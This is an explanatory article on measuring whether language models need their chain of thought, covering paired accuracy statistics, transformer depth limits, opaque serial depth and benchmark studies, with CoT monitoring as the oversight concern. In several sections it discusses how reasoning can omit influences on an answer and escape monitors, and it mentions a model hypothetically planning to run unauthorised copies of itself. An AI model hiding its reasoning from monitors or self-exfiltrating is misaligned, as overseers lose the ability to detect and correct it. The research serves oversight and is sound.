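# Using accuracy with and without chain of thought to test whether a language model needs its reasoning

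## How the paired comparison works

A language model can answer a question immediately or write out its reasoning first. Researchers often give one model the same questions both ways and compare its accuracy. They usually conclude that the model needed the reasoning if it scores much higher with it, and that the reasoning was dispensable if the scores are about the same. In its basic form, the method requires no access to the model's internals. It comes from work on raising models' scores, but more recently researchers have used it to judge how useful a model's written reasoning is for oversight.

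Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the effect with an arithmetic problem in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted for the answer alone. When prompted for steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

### Tokens, passes and the two conditions

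Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number 1854, which consists of two tokens, "185" and "4". To produce one token, the network runs once from its input to a prediction of what comes next, which is called a forward pass. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. Every pass goes through the same fixed stack of layers, which limits how many dependent steps one pass can carry out. But each pass also takes in the text the model has already written, so a model that has written "23 − 20 = 3" can use the 3 in a later addition.

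A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A direct answer has no reasoning text before it. A direct answer can still take more than one forward pass, as the answer 1854 does, but the model has no written intermediate results when it begins answering.

Experimenters can produce the two conditions in several ways. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, with reasoning in one condition and bare answers in the other, and the model followed the pattern. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no examples and added only the instruction "Let's think step by step". Sprague and colleagues used instructions for both conditions, with wording such as "immediately generate the answer" for the direct one. A stricter method is to prefill the start of the model's reply with text. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues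 (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, began the reply with "The final answer is:", so that only an answer could sensibly come next. Some recent models also have a setting that switches the reasoning off. Experimenters can also insert the prefill partway through a CoT to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer, which researchers call early answering or forced answering.

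A model told to "immediately generate the answer" may still write two lines of working first. The direct-answer score then reflects some CoT, and the difference between the conditions shrinks. Sprague and colleagues checked for this by recording where in each output the answer appeared. Scoring also requires a program to find the answer in the output, which is harder in a long CoT than in a one-word reply. Answers that the program misses lower the measured accuracy regardless of how well the model reasoned, so they adjusted the program for each model and dataset until few outputs remained unreadable.

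### From a prompting method to a question about oversight

Wei and colleagues credit earlier work on intermediate steps, including that of Nye and colleagues (2021), who showed that models predict the output of Python programs better when they first predict the intermediate results line by line. Wei and colleagues then showed that a large model would write useful reasoning without any further training, given about eight examples, and compared accuracy with and without that reasoning across many tasks. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, the accuracy of PaLM 540B (a Google model with 540 billion parameters) rose from 17.9% without the reasoning to 56.9% with it.

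Their aim was a better score, but they also tested what in the CoT produced it. They used another Google model, LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with standard prompting and 14.3% with CoT. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer. The dots are filler tokens, which take the place of reasoning but carry no information about the question, and accuracy with them was 6.4%. In another variant, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, and accuracy was 6.1%. In these tests, LaMDA's accuracy rose only when it wrote actual reasoning before its answer, so extra tokens alone did not explain the gain. LaMDA solved few of these problems under any prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger model would respond to the same variants.

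Developers have since begun to train reasoning models, which by default write long CoTs before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a different use for these CoTs, in which automated systems called CoT monitors read them and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. They give two reasons why such monitoring might work. On some tasks a model has to write out its reasoning to complete them, which they call necessity, and on others it merely tends to do so, which they call propensity.

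The distinction between necessity and propensity matters because a propensity can change. If a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning, it can omit a revealing step without losing accuracy, and future training might push it to do so, for instance by rewarding shorter CoTs. A model that needs the text would fail more often if it omitted the step. This is why the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes CoT monitoring as most effective against harms that require complex reasoning, where the CoT is likely to be necessary. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity. Comparing accuracy with and without CoT is an obvious first attempt to find out.

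Reasoning is necessary if, under stated conditions, the model could not have reached the answer without it, and optional if the model writes it but could have reached the same answer anyway. These conditions include the prompt, the method of suppressing the CoT and any tools the model may use. Reasoning that is necessary for one model may be optional for another.

### Four outcomes for every question

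The accuracy gap is accuracy with CoT minus accuracy with a direct answer, on the same questions. Because the questions are the same, each one has a pair of results and falls into one of four groups. Take an invented test of 200 questions:

| | Right directly | Wrong directly | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right with CoT | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Wrong with CoT | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

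The model is right on 150 of 200 questions with CoT (75%) and on 90 of 200 directly (45%), so the gap is 30 percentage points. The 80 questions that it gets right both ways count equally towards the two accuracies and drop out of the subtraction, and the 40 that it gets wrong both ways count towards neither. What remains is the number it gets right only with CoT minus the number it gets right only directly:

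gap = (70 − 10) / 200 = 0.30

A test of 200 questions is a sample, and another 200 of the same kind would give a somewhat different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for comparing two models on one set of questions, and it applies equally to one model in two conditions. Give each question a difference score: +1 if the model is right only with CoT, −1 if it is right only directly, 0 otherwise. The gap is the mean of these scores. If *b* questions score +1 and *c* score −1 out of *n*, the standard error of the gap is very nearly

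√{ [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n } = √{ [ 0.40 − 0.09 ] / 200 } ≈ 0.039

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±7.7 points, so the gap plausibly lies between about 22 and 38 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give ±9.1. Pairing narrows the interval because questions that are easy in one condition tend to be easy in the other. The model gets 80 questions right both ways, compared with about 68 expected if success with CoT were unrelated to success without it.

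Miller also warns that questions that come in groups, such as several on one passage of text, are not independent. On one reading benchmark, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

McNemar's test, a common significance test for paired data like this, uses only the questions on which the two conditions disagree (*TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI). If CoT made no difference on balance, about 40 of the 80 disagreements here should favor each condition. A split of 70 to 10 is far more uneven than chance would be likely to produce. The choice among versions of the test begins to matter when there are few disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the mid-*p* version performs well in that case.

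Of the 150 questions that the model got right with CoT, it missed 70 (47%) when it answered directly and got the other 80 right both ways. This 47% is more informative about whether the model needed its reasoning than the 30-point gap in accuracy, which does not measure the share of correct answers that depended on CoT. The two accuracies alone don't determine that share either. With accuracies of 75% and 45%, the model could have got anywhere from 40 to 90 questions right in both conditions. That leaves 60 to 110 right only with CoT, or 40% to 73% of the 150 correct answers. An experimenter needs the paired results to calculate the exact share.

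Gains and losses can also cancel. Suppose that on another 200 questions the model is right both ways on 50, right only with CoT on 40, right only directly on 40, and wrong both ways on 70. Its accuracy is 45% in each condition, so the gap is zero even though CoT changed the result on 80 questions. Of the 90 questions the model got right with CoT, it got 40 wrong when it answered directly. McNemar's test would not detect this, because its null hypothesis is that gains and losses are equally likely. The accuracies would be the same if the model were right both ways on 90 questions and wrong both ways on 110, but then CoT would not have changed whether any answer was correct.

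Some researchers therefore look at the same-answer rate, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without CoT, whether or not that answer is right. The four groups are not enough to calculate this rate, because a model that gets a question wrong both times may have given two different wrong answers. In the first example, the model gives the same answer to the 80 questions it gets right both times, but it may not have done so for the 40 it gets wrong both times, so the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

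Randomness in the model's answers also affects the counts in the individual cells. Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and found, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, that it typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. If a model gets a question right with probability *p* with CoT and *q* directly, one run of each will put the question in the "only with CoT" cell with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and in the "only directly" cell with probability *q*(1 − *p*). The difference between these is *p* − *q*, so the noise does not bias the gap, but it adds questions to both cells. For example, forty questions that the model gets right half the time, with or without CoT, will put about ten in each cell.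 Noise of this size could account for all 10 of the questions in the first example that the model got right only directly, and for about 10 of the 70 it got right only with CoT.

The remedy is to estimate the probability of a correct answer instead of scoring a single result. Miller recommends averaging over repeated answers or, without CoT, reading the probability of the correct answer from the model's output. Bürger et al. used both methods, reading output probabilities for the direct condition and averaging over CoTs sampled in batches of 1,000 for the CoT condition. Wei et al. and Sprague et al. mostly took the most probable token at every step, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how close the model came to a different answer.

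### What the two levels suggest

The same gap between accuracy with and without chain of thought can occur at very different levels of accuracy, so judging whether a model needs its reasoning requires looking at both scores. Four combinations of the two occur often, and Wei and colleagues' results include an example of each.

| Direct answer | With CoT | Usual reading | Case (accuracy, direct → with CoT) |
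|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The reasoning was probably necessary on many questions | PaLM 540B on GSM8K, 17.9% → 56.9% |
| High | High | The reasoning was optional on most questions | PaLM 540B on SingleOp, 94.1% → 94.1% |
| Low | Low | No conclusion about necessity | UL2 20B on GSM8K, 4.1% → 4.4% |
| High | Lower | CoT hurts | GPT-3 175B on CSQA, 79.5% → 73.5% |

On GSM8K, the evidence that PaLM needs its reasoning is fairly strong even without the paired results. The two accuracies imply that, when answering directly, PaLM missed at least two thirds of the questions it got right with CoT. This inference assumes that the direct condition was fair, because a model may answer badly without CoT if its prompt is unsuitable. Guessing can also affect the comparison. Guesses rarely succeed on GSM8K because it asks for a number, but on a multiple-choice test with five options, guessing alone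 scores about 20%, so some correct direct answers will be luck. Bürger and colleagues chose tasks with many possible answers partly for this reason.

SingleOp consists of word problems with a single arithmetic step, and PaLM answered nearly all of them correctly both with and without CoT. At this accuracy ceiling, the gap is small whatever the reasoning does. The small gap is informative here because the direct answers show that the model could solve nearly all the problems without CoT. But the 5.9% it got wrong in each condition may not be the same questions, so it may have needed its reasoning for a few questions even though the gap is exactly zero.

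UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, had a gap of 0.3 points on GSM8K, almost the same as PaLM's gap of 0.0 on SingleOp. But UL2 was at the floor, meaning it failed at the task both with and without chain of thought, so its small gap doesn't show whether the problems require reasoning. PaLM's results on GSM8K suggest that they do, for a model that can make use of reasoning. A table that listed only the gaps, without the accuracies, could lead readers to draw the same conclusion about UL2 on GSM8K and PaLM on SingleOp.

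CSQA is a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. With CoT, accuracy on CSQA fell by 6 points for GPT-3 and by 4.4 points for Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, but rose by 1.8 points for PaLM 540B. Whether CoT hurts therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Even when CoT lowers a model's overall accuracy, the model may have needed the reasoning for some questions but lost more answers on others.

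### Average benefit, necessity and faithfulness

People use these results to support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that CoT helps on average across a set of questions. The accuracy gap measures this directly, and it is what someone needs to know when deciding whether reasoning is worth the extra computation.

The average gain from CoT also doesn't show that CoT was necessary for a particular answer. In the example with 200 questions, CoT raises accuracy by 30 points, but this is no evidence of necessity for any of the 80 answers that the model got right both with and without CoT. The 70 that it got right only with CoT are candidates. To confirm one of them, an experimenter has to show that the model practically never gives that answer without CoT, which takes more than one failed attempt. Bürger and colleagues require the probability of giving the answer directly to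 be below 1%.

The remaining claim is that the CoT is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. The clearest failure is post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has in effect settled on its answer. The accuracy gap is only indirect evidence about faithfulness. If the model can reach the answer without a CoT, the CoT it writes may be post-hoc, but the model may also have used the written steps to reach its answer. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring. They think that reading reasoning the model doesn't need can catch some misbehaviour, but that a benign-looking CoT of that kind is weak evidence of safety.

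Bürger and colleagues tested whether monitoring a model's chain of thought (CoT) can fail even when the model needs the CoT. By their account, Emmons and colleagues (2025) had attributed the known monitoring failures to post-hoc reasoning on tasks where the model did not need the CoT, and argued that the CoT becomes monitorable when it is necessary. Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records from a thyroid dataset with ten possible diagnoses, and kept only cases that the model had almost no chance of diagnosing correctly without a CoT. Then they deleted one item from a record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how far the rate of correct diagnoses fell. If a model is right 60% of the time with the item and 45% without it, the item must have influenced at least (60 − 45)/60, or a quarter, of the correct answers.

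By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. A second language model, used as a judge, classified almost none of the CoTs as using either item in the reasoning. The CoT was necessary, but it left out information that had helped determine the answer.

The estimate applies to a collection of answers and cannot show which individual answers the item influenced. The result also depends on the assumption that an item with a measurable effect is important enough that a CoT ought to mention it. The diagnoses are a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour, and the largest model the team tested had 31 billion parameters. Despite these limits, the result refutes the general inference that a necessary CoT is faithful, because one clear class of exceptions is enough to do so.

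Other tests also find omissions in larger models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)* reports that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model, neither the reasoning nor the visible answer acknowledged the hint. Comparing accuracy with and without CoT would not have revealed those omissions.

Bürger and colleagues explain how a model can need its CoT even when the CoT omits part of its reasoning. A model might need the CoT to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass. It would fail without the CoT, but its reasoning about age would not have to appear in the text. They conjecture that an influence on the answer becomes difficult to omit only when the model needs many consecutive passes to work it out. They think it very likely that the tasks of Emmons and colleagues, where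 monitoring worked almost perfectly, were ones where the model needed to do this.

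## What theory says a model cannot do in one pass

How many consecutive passes a task takes depends on how the language model computes. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens in a text in parallel. Within each layer, a transformer does a vast number of multiplications and additions at once. The fixed number of layers mainly limits calculations that must be done in sequence, with each step using the result of the one before.

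Results move from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing down an intermediate result as resetting its depth to zero. The paper also uses this to explain why a row of dots did nothing for LaMDA, since dots carry no result back to the first layer.

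### A parallel task and a serial one

Li and colleagues tested the idea on tasks of both kinds. One was modular addition, where the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by 7. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a network can count how often each one occurs and combine the counts without needing more layers for longer lists.

Another task was to combine a list of permutations of five elements. This is like tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups while following a list of instructions for rearranging the cups. Swapping two instructions usually changes where the ball ends up, so counting how often each instruction appears isn't enough to find it. Nobody knows a way to find the ball in a fixed number of parallel steps however long the list is, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

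The team trained transformers from scratch on each task, with and without CoT. In the CoT condition, the model learned to output the partial result after each item, and its earlier outputs were available as input. Training on partial results also provides more information than training on final answers alone, which might help the model regardless of depth. To control for that, the team trained the model without CoT to predict the same partial results but never fed them back as input.

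On the permutation task, accuracy without CoT mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models with CoT solved the task well. On modular addition, even models with few layers did well without CoT on lists of moderate length. They did much better with CoT on long lists, so accuracy with and without CoT can differ even on a task that a transformer can in principle do in one pass.

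### The theorems

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to prove limits that hold for every setting of a network's weights. A circuit is a diagram of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These circuits may also use a gate that outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1.

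Earlier work had placed transformers without CoT inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how this limit changes with the number of tokens the model may write before it answers an input of *n* tokens.

| Tokens of CoT | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
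| About *n* | Any task that a finite-state machine can do, including following the ball under the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues proved that if a circuit with *T* gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it with about *T* tokens of CoT, one for each gate. In their construction, the model looks up the values of a gate's two inputs at each step, either in the prompt or in the text it has already written, then computes the gate's value and writes it down. The circuit's depth doesn't matter because the model reads each written value back in at its first layer.

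They also showed why a very short CoT adds little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are 2^*T* possible chains of *T* tokens, and a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. When *T* is about log *n*, this makes the circuit larger but leaves its depth constant. This result is mildly reassuring for experiments where a direct answer is several tokens long and so takes several passes. But a proof about growth rates can't show that five extra tokens make no difference to a particular model.

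All of these results depend on assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The claim that a transformer cannot follow the cups in one pass therefore depends on a widely believed conjecture.

What a transformer can compute in one pass also depends on its numerical precision. Merrill and Sabharwal let precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues also considered fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware, and showed that transformers without CoT are then limited to a smaller circuit class that lacks majority gates. Circuits in that class provably cannot tell whether a long list contains an even number of 1s. This task is modular addition with 2 in place of 7, so with fixed precision the standard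 example of a parallel task becomes impossible in one pass for long enough lists.

The positive results also depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other tokens) and a slightly modified normalisation step. The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

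The impossibility results also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they are hard to apply to one model and one question. In the cups example, a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 instructions take about ten rounds. A network with a fixed number of layers will fail once the list is long enough, but one with dozens of layers might handle quite long lists. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) proves a similar result for another task. Constant-depth transformers can solve that task only with CoT, but transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve it without CoT.

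### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a number for a particular network instead of growth rates. This number, the opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation that a model can carry out between two points that people can interpret. In an ordinary language model these points are the tokens, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

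The length is measured in elementary operations. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one, as does applying a function to a single number. Adding four numbers counts as two, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. In general, a sum of *n* numbers has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up.

They illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

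- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies an activation function (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights in parallel (1), adds the four products (2) and applies the activation function (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, but finding that circuit is generally intractable, so researchers count the steps in the network as built.

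Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Bound for a text of *T* tokens | Bound at full length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the total. The other four attend to the whole text, and each adds 181 at the full length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in the token, a final normalisation and choosing the next token add another 48. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8.

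These are counts of single arithmetic operations, so a bound of 4,490 allows far fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning. The bound applies to each token separately. If Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens of CoT, the whole computation can be up to about 4.5 million operations deep, but at most 4,490 sequential operations are hidden between one token and the next.

A recurrent network's opaque serial depth grows faster with the length of the text than a transformer's. Let *L* be the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the number of values that represent each token. The transformer's depth grows at most in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). For a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the bound is proportional to (*L* + *T*) log *D*. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens raises log₂ *T* from about 17 to about 18, so the transformer's bound barely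 changes, while the recurrent network's nearly doubles. Some researchers have also proposed models that feed their internal state back into the first layer in place of written tokens. If people cannot interpret that state, 1,000 such steps make the opaque depth 1,000 times that of a single pass.

### Deciding what counts as interpretable

The result depends heavily on which points one treats as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in steps, passing information between the steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its bound at 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, if people can interpret this information, and at 608,016, or 28.6 times, if they can't.

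Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to judge whether a point in a model's computation is interpretable, but concede that they lack a precise definition. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count a point as interpretable if it meets three conditions. The model must have started with pre-training on material that people can understand, such as text or code. Its possible outputs at that point must still be the tokens it learned in pre-training, with no new symbols or blends of tokens. And developers must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal state.

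The two teams disagree about some designs. If a model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count this as interpretable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not. Sheffield and colleagues also chose to ignore the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning in the Redwood rule, so that developers could calculate the opaque depth before training a model. A model can therefore have a low opaque depth even if reinforcement learning has made its CoT illegible.

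They also count operations differently. One of their gates can perform any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations often fit into one gate. After rearranging some of the computation to do more in parallel, they get a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the figure of 4,490 for the same network. A depth figure is therefore useful mainly for comparing models counted under the same rules. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret architectures report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

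Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open-weight models, depth closely tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeded a depth of 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass, and if that continues, it will double only every three to four years. Two models were unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses a partly recurrent design, which they consider a real if modest concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure that adds 12,200 to the depth of one path, but the procedure takes little compute, acts on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so they attribute the model's high score to a flaw in their measure.

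### Architecture and trained model

If a task needs a serial computation longer than a model's opaque depth, the model has to write part of it down, whatever its training. For shorter computations, the bound doesn't settle whether a particular model needs chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting such results with the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

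Wei and colleagues' cafeteria problem takes one subtraction and one addition, yet the model got it wrong when it answered directly. A shortage of depth is an unlikely explanation, since even Gemma 3 1B has a depth bound in the thousands. To solve the problem in one pass, a network has to do the subtraction in its earlier layers and leave the result where later layers can use it. The architecture has room for this, but training may not have produced it.

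Reasoning can be necessary in two senses. It is necessary for an architecture if no setting of the weights would let a network of that design do the task in one pass. It is necessary for a trained model if that model can't do the task in one pass with the weights it has. An accuracy gap is evidence of necessity for the trained model, and large gaps can appear even on tasks that require far fewer sequential steps than the architecture can perform in one pass.

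Further training can remove a trained model's need for CoT, and developers have tried to teach models to do several written steps in one pass. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), these models are still subject to the same one-pass limit as any other. Training might therefore close the gap on cafeteria problems, but not on a task that is too deep for the architecture. For oversight, this makes a need for CoT that comes from the architecture much more durable than one that comes from how the model was trained.

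The gap can also vanish on a task that is serial in general if the model remembers the answer. Suppose a model has to start with 2 and square it five times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and Li and colleagues chose repeated squaring (with remainders) as one of their tasks that are hard to do in parallel. But the answer, 4,294,967,296, is 2³², which appears in many texts about computers, so the model may well recall it. Recall is much less likely to help if the model has to start with 37 and keep only the remainder after division by 101 each time.

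Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out this shortcut in their definition by limiting the size of the circuit, since a table of the right output for every possible input would be exponentially large. But a trained model can do well on a benchmark with only the table entries for the inputs in that benchmark.

Standard benchmarks are hard to use as a check on the theory because models may remember the answers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) treats MMLU and ARC, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, as tasks in TC⁰, and reports accuracies of 68% to 95% when models could write no more than 32 tokens. Those accuracies fit the theory, but models that had learned many of the facts could also reach them. TC⁰ describes how a problem scales as its inputs grow without limit, which a fixed set of exam questions cannot measure. The 32-token limit also allows up to 32 passes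 rather than one, as the paper acknowledges.

Sheffield and colleagues agree that what a model can do without CoT is closer to what matters for oversight than its circuit depth. They still prefer depth as their main measure, partly because nobody can test a model's abilities before training it. Test results also depend on how hard the experimenter tries to elicit an ability. Too little effort may make the model seem less able than it is, and heavy fine-tuning may teach it something it could not do before.

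The case for relying on depth also assumes that dangerous behaviour takes a lot of serial thought. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a plan to run unauthorised copies of a model inside a company, for example, would probably need many rounds of developing and revising a strategy. This is a plausible intuition, but nobody has calculated how much serial thought such tasks require. The researchers also grant that a model could do some harmful things with very little hidden serial reasoning.

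## Benchmark comparisons across many tasks

Researchers measure task by task what a trained model can do without writing out its reasoning, because theory can't settle the question. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues published the broadest such study at the time. They collected published comparisons and ran their own on 20 datasets with 14 models. They concluded that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and that direct answers do about as well on most other tasks.

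### The published comparisons

The team began with the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 516, and the team read those and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts, the team used the best one for each condition, so a badly worded direct prompt was less likely to inflate the gap. They left out models fine-tuned to write CoT and methods that sample several CoTs per question.

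On average, CoT raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could carry out, such as sorting words), by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. Across these three kinds of task, the average score rose from 45.5 without CoT to 56.9 with it. Across all other tasks, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8, which the team did not count as an improvement because CoT uses more computation. The two groups of tasks had almost the same average with CoT, so nearly all the difference between them was in the scores without it.

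Some of the largest gains outside these three categories came from tasks with a symbolic part. One task in BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of difficult questions, appears to be about navigation but requires counting steps. Another, in MMLU, requires the model to combine its judgements on two independent moral questions into one answer. A few gains had no such explanation, including those on tests where models state how confident they are.

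### The team's own experiments

For their own tests, Sprague and colleagues called a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a widely accepted formal system, as 12 × 4 does. A question about where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day does not. Averaged over the 14 models, the accuracies were:

| Kind of task | Direct answer | With CoT | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
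| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

They report gains from CoT of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, though their full results include slightly larger gains of 67.2 and 45.3. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gained the 66.9 points by going from 18.5% to 85.4%. When answering directly, it must therefore have missed at least 78% of the problems it solved with CoT.

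The mathematical average understates the gain on most of the tests it covers. It includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, on which every model scored between 18% and 28% both with and without chain of thought. These scores are close to guessing, so GPQA's gap is about zero and lowers the average. The average gap on the other three mathematical datasets was about 37 points.

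Some of the small gaps elsewhere are real. The team tested the gains on 13 knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense datasets, using a strict significance threshold adjusted for the number of tests. In 59 of the comparisons, about a third, the gain was significant. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro, accounted for 26 of these. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps, 10 of the 14 models gained significantly.

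### Checking the two conditions

The models followed the instruction to answer immediately. In the direct condition without worked examples, the answer began within the first 70 characters on average for every model and dataset. With CoT, it began between 150 and 2,700 characters into the output.

Unreadable answers were a bigger problem. The scoring program failed to find an answer in up to about 15% of outputs, though usually in far fewer, and the failures could fall mostly on one condition. On GSM8K, the program found all of Llama 3.1 70B's direct answers but missed 10.5% of its CoT answers, and the model's CoT accuracy was 85.6%. When the prompt included worked examples, the program missed only 0.1% of the CoT answers and CoT accuracy rose to 96.1%. The gap between CoT and direct accuracy grew from 49 to 57 points, probably mostly because the model put its answers where the program could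 find them.

### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues also asked whether a model needs written reasoning for planning (setting out the quantities in a problem and how they relate) or for execution (calculating the result). For math problems, the model wrote its plan as a short Python program. It then either gave the answer immediately or worked through the program step by step. In another condition, a Python interpreter ran the program.

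They ran these tests on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers. Llama 3.1 70B scored as follows:

| Condition | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary CoT | 96.1% | 47.8% |
| Plan, run by Python | 94.4% | 68.0% |

Writing a plan raised the score by only 3 points on each test. Python got the right answer from 94% of the plans on GSM8K, so the plans were mostly sound. The model needed space to write down the intermediate results. As with the cafeteria problem, this need probably reflects a limit of the trained model and not of its architecture. It also depends on the tools available, since a model with an interpreter still had to write the program but not the arithmetic.

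The split was less clear in logic. On the easier deduction questions in ContextHub, a set of logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% when it answered directly, 55.8% when it answered straight after writing a formal plan, and 73.0% with CoT. Most of the gain came with the plan. But the questions have three possible answers, so the direct score was well below the 33% or so expected from random guessing. Llama 2 7B, an older model, scored only 8.3% directly on the same kind of question without worked examples. Scores this low suggest that the models favored a particular wrong option when they answered directly. Part of the gap may therefore come from that bias, which makes the gap weaker evidence that the reasoning was necessary.

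### Models that reason without being asked

In the 2024 experiments, the prompt determined whether a model reasoned. Prompts control this less reliably now that developers have trained models to reason by default. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per condition. The three conditions were an instruction to answer without explanation, an instruction to think step by step, and neither instruction. With neither, most of the models without built-in reasoning wrote a short CoT anyway.

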